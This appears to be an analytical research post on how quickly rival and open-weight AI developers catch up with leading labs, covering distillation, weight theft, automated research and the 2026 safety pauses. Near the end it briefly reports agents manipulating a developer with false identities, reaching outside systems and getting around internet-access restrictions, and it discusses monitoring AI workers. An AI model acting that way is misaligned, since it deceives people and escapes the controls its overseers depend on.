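Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how soon a capability reaches people outside the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent record-holder that wasn't significantly better than the best open model. If the open model must score higher outright, the average lag rises to six months.

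Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. In July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some observers thought it had closed the gap. It later scored 157.3 on the index, a level that American models had passed four to five months earlier. scaling01 had estimated almost the same lag from preliminary data.

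The lag depends a lot on the test. On the Artificial Analysis Index, which gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding tasks, scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 is only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Kimi K3 also matched Claude Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level code that makes computations run efficiently on a chip. Researchers need such code to test new designs quickly, so anyone with enough chips now has an excellent tool for one part of AI research. But on the hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

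Open models also lag further behind in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

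All these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The exclusivity period depends instead on how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If a leader discovered a paradigm shift tomorrow and its scores doubled, the gap measured this way would not change.

The forward-looking gap is usually harder to estimate because it requires a forecast. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimates its score at 161. scaling01 extended Moonshot's trend and expected the company to reach that level in late December, 8.6 months after the launch. Extending the trend for the best Chinese models from any company gave 11 months. Both figures are well above the backward-looking gap of four to five months, but they assume that the trends continue.

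### What public scores leave out

An index can include only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its limited launch. The public got Fable 5 in June, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. If the estimate of 161 is right, Anthropic's staff had a model roughly as good as GPT-5.5 Pro two months before OpenAI released it. The record list has OpenAI in the lead throughout those months. OpenAI presumably had unreleased models as well, so the public can't tell which company was ahead.

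Release dates can be misleading about which developer is ahead. OpenAI announced o3's results in December 2024 but didn't release the model until April 2025. In between, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record among released models, though OpenAI had built a better one months earlier.

If two companies each keep their models to themselves for three months, the delay doesn't change the gap between them, but it does put everyone else further behind. Fable 5 reached the public about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. If an open-weight model matches it another four months later, a university group gets the capability between seven and eight months after Anthropic did. Withholding models therefore widens the gap between large and small developers more than the gaps among the large ones.

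The scores also don't measure how much compute a model needs to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 reports that it generally needs more reasoning than American models to reach an answer. Two companies whose models score equally could therefore run very different numbers of automated researchers on the same chips. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more closely to the public tests.

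For paradigm shifts, a matching score also doesn't prove that the rival has found the same method, because it may have trained a much larger model of the old kind. A rival may also have the method already but not yet have released a product that uses it. The median delay of three and a half months is therefore only a rough guide to how long a company has a discovery to itself.

### Why catching up costs less than leading

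Followers usually reach a level of capability that has already been achieved with far less computing power than the first developer used. Epoch AI's database includes estimates of training compute for several pairs of models with similar scores.

| Earlier model | Later model with a similar or higher score | Time between | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | 21 months | 6 times |
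| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 3 months | 8 times |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.5 months | 7 times |

These pairs don't give a steady annual rate. General progress in algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about threefold a year, can't explain an eightfold saving in three months. DeepSeek's unusually efficient engineering probably explains part of the difference, and learning from other companies' models may explain another part. The American figures are outsiders' estimates, and Epoch AI labels the one for GPT-5 speculative. Every pair I chose ends with a DeepSeek model, so another follower might save less.

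A follower also needs less compute for experiments, because it knows which direction worked and can skip many of the leader's failures. Experiments took an estimated 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If a follower needs a third of the leader's compute for experiments and a seventh for the final run, it needs about 31% of the leader's compute in total.

A developer can stay close behind the leader with much less computing power. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimates that the United States has about ten times China's computing power and links this to a lead of about seven months. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. A developer whose computing power grew at that rate would need about 30 months to increase it tenfold. Chinese companies are only about seven months behind, so they must be making up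 most of the difference with methods that need less computing power. They would lose that advantage if the next paradigm shift produced gains only in very large training runs.

### Building on the leader's own model

The argument for a durable lead depends on each model mainly helping its owner to build the next one. But rivals can use the leader's best model for their own research if it is on sale. For example, a leader might spend $5 billion on a model, then use it to build a better one for another $5 billion. A rival that rents the second model could use it to build the third, without having paid to develop either of the first two. Self-improving AI would then favour the fast follower, which can spend less on research and still reach the next step first.

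The flaw in this argument is that renting the leader's model gives a rival the model's labour, but not the leader's training code, data or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The rival still has to bring its own model up to the same level, and the rented model may contain little information about how it was built.

The leader also starts earlier. Suppose it takes four months to build the third model with the second one's help, and the leader uses the second model internally for six weeks before selling access to it. An otherwise equal rival then finishes six weeks after the leader. To finish first, the rival would have to do four months' work in about two and a half. Renting the leader's model can therefore shorten the lead to roughly the period of internal use, but the rival needs some other advantage to overtake. It could gain one by spending the money it has saved on looking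 for a paradigm shift.

A leader can defend itself by keeping its best model internal, though it gives up some revenue. This achieves little if a competitor sells an equally good model, because rivals will rent that instead. The defence works best for a company that is well ahead, and helps it stay ahead.

Rationing access is a milder defence. Chen and colleagues' agents cost $4 an hour, and at that rate a workforce the size of Anthropic's 30,000 agents would cost about $1 billion a year. A large rival could afford this, but the seller would notice such a large order and could refuse it. The rival might then spread its use over many accounts or buy through resellers. Limits on using a model for AI research, like those in Fable 5, also make the model less useful to a competitor.

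The leader can also hide its model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. That makes the model harder to copy but doesn't stop a rival from using it as a research assistant.

### How discoveries get out

A rival can distil a model without seeing its hidden reasoning, by training on its final answers. scaling01 notes that using a stronger model to judge a weaker one's answers can also count as distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly reported attempts to distil its models, which it traced to Chinese laboratories, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. No one outside the companies knows how much distillation helped.

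Scaling01 found that the leading Chinese labs had improved faster than the American ones on the Artificial Analysis Index since the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute. The cause could be distillation, training aimed at that index's benchmarks, or the fact that catching up is easier than leading. Scaling01 found no sign on Epoch AI's index that Chinese models would overtake American ones.

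Distillation probably spreads skills more easily than paradigm shifts. A student model can learn to solve the problems its teacher solves, and the teacher's answers may hint at how the teacher was trained. But if the next shift let a model keep learning after its release, training on its answers would give the student what the teacher had learned so far, but not the ability to keep learning. The rival would match the leader's scores for a while, then fall behind again until it worked out the method.

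Stealing a model's weights gives a rival much more. The thief can study how the model works and run as many copies as its chips allow, with no rationing or restrictions on research. Chips then become the main limit, and export controls on them can be evaded. Epoch AI finds trade data consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. But if the leader continues to gain 14 points a year, the stolen model will be seven points behind after six months unless the thief improves it.

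Staff take ideas with them when they change jobs. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in 2026 with several senior researchers to found Discovery Loop, a start-up that aims to automate machine-learning research. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, went to OpenAI to lead its work on recursive self-improvement, so a leading company can gain knowledge this way as well as lose it. Departing staff can take a paradigm shift to a rival more easily than they can take refinements, which are spread across code and many people's habits.

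Some developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, share their discoveries by publishing the weights of their models, which anyone can then build on. This limits how far small groups can fall behind, as long as at least one capable developer keeps publishing. The leading American companies, however, have become more guarded about their methods, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report suggest.

### Whether AI workers keep secrets better

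If automated researchers replace most of a laboratory's staff, fewer people will know its secrets. Employees can resign, talk to friends or join a competitor, but an AI agent does none of these on its own unless something goes wrong. A company can record everything its agents write, delete their memories after a project and give each one only the information it needs. A handful of people could direct thousands of agents, and other AI systems could monitor those people for leaks. Imposing such controls on human staff, as a state weapons programme might want to do, would be expensive, slow the work and drive good researchers away.

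Automated research could give the leading developer more time before rivals catch up, especially if an AI system discovered the paradigm shift itself. Perhaps ten people would need to understand the idea, whereas several hundred people in a laboratory might know of it today.

Outsiders would still see some signs of the work. Large data centres are visible from space, investors want to know what they are paying for, and people would notice if a company used far more computing power than it needed to serve its customers. A rival would learn from these clues that something important was happening, but not what the method was.

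But automated researchers are also a target for theft. Someone who steals the weights of a model trained on the laboratory's private results may get nearly all of a project at once, whereas a departing employee remembers only part of it. Current agents also don't reliably stay within their limits. Axios reports that an Anthropic agent in a security test invented false identities and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code. In other tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real outside systems. An agent that can get out of a test environment could also carry secrets out, intentionally or not.

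### New companies that automate research

A newcomer can challenge the leader without training a frontier model if it can rent or build good research automation. In February 2026, a system by Johan Land led ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, for nine days. This shows that a small entrant can sometimes outperform the large companies, though a brief lead on one benchmark is far from a paradigm shift.

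Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up led by Richard Socher, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build AI that improves itself. Socher (2026), in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, presents a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result for errors and cheating, and chooses what to try next. It produced three results:

- In NanoChat, where each candidate model gets five minutes of training, the system reduced the prediction error from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte. Dozens of people with hundreds of agents had produced the previous best. The new design reached the same quality as the old one about 1.3 times as fast.
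- In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, it cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. People had already set 83 records there. The organisers had not yet confirmed the new time.
- Across 235 GPU kernels, it raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1 is the estimated best possible. This closed 18% of the remaining gap.

On NanoChat, the system did more than adjust settings. It added tables that store information about pairs and triples of neighbouring words or word fragments, and fed this information into the network's attention mechanism. But the technique resembles existing ones, so it isn't a clear case of invention. All three tasks also had a fixed score and a quick test, and automated research already did well under those conditions. Socher himself calls the work a first step and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that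 can redesign all its own parts.

The results still weaken the idea that only the leading developers can automate research well. Recursive's system beat a large community on public tasks, and at least two of its three results took only a day or two. But nobody has shown that it would beat the systems inside OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't compete in public, or that it could find a method whose benefits appear only at scale.

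A start-up that found such a method would need far more chips to exploit it. Discovery Loop gets money and computing power from Google, so Google may well share in the benefits of any breakthrough it makes, as it did when it bought the Toronto group's company. New entrants could therefore lead to shifts originating in more places without greatly changing which companies profit from them.

### The pauses of 2026

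The leading companies also slowed their own work in 2026 for safety reasons. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and said it had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

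Pauses of this length let rivals catch up only slightly. The frontier usually advances about half a point on Epoch AI's index in two weeks, and OpenAI led Anthropic by two points in September. Even if OpenAI had made no progress during those two weeks, it would have lost only about a quarter of that lead. But its other research continued, and Anthropic was also holding back some of its own training. A Chinese developer four to five months behind could have closed about a tenth of the gap.

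OpenAI's next pause, in late September, was broader. After one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access, the company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. An automated researcher can't run experiments without tools, so a pause like this takes away the leader's best researchers and delays its next model. If OpenAI's staff had to return from Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 162, they would have a weaker model than Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

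OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters. OpenAI loses sales by holding the model back, but competitors cannot rent or distil it, and OpenAI keeps whatever it learned from building it.
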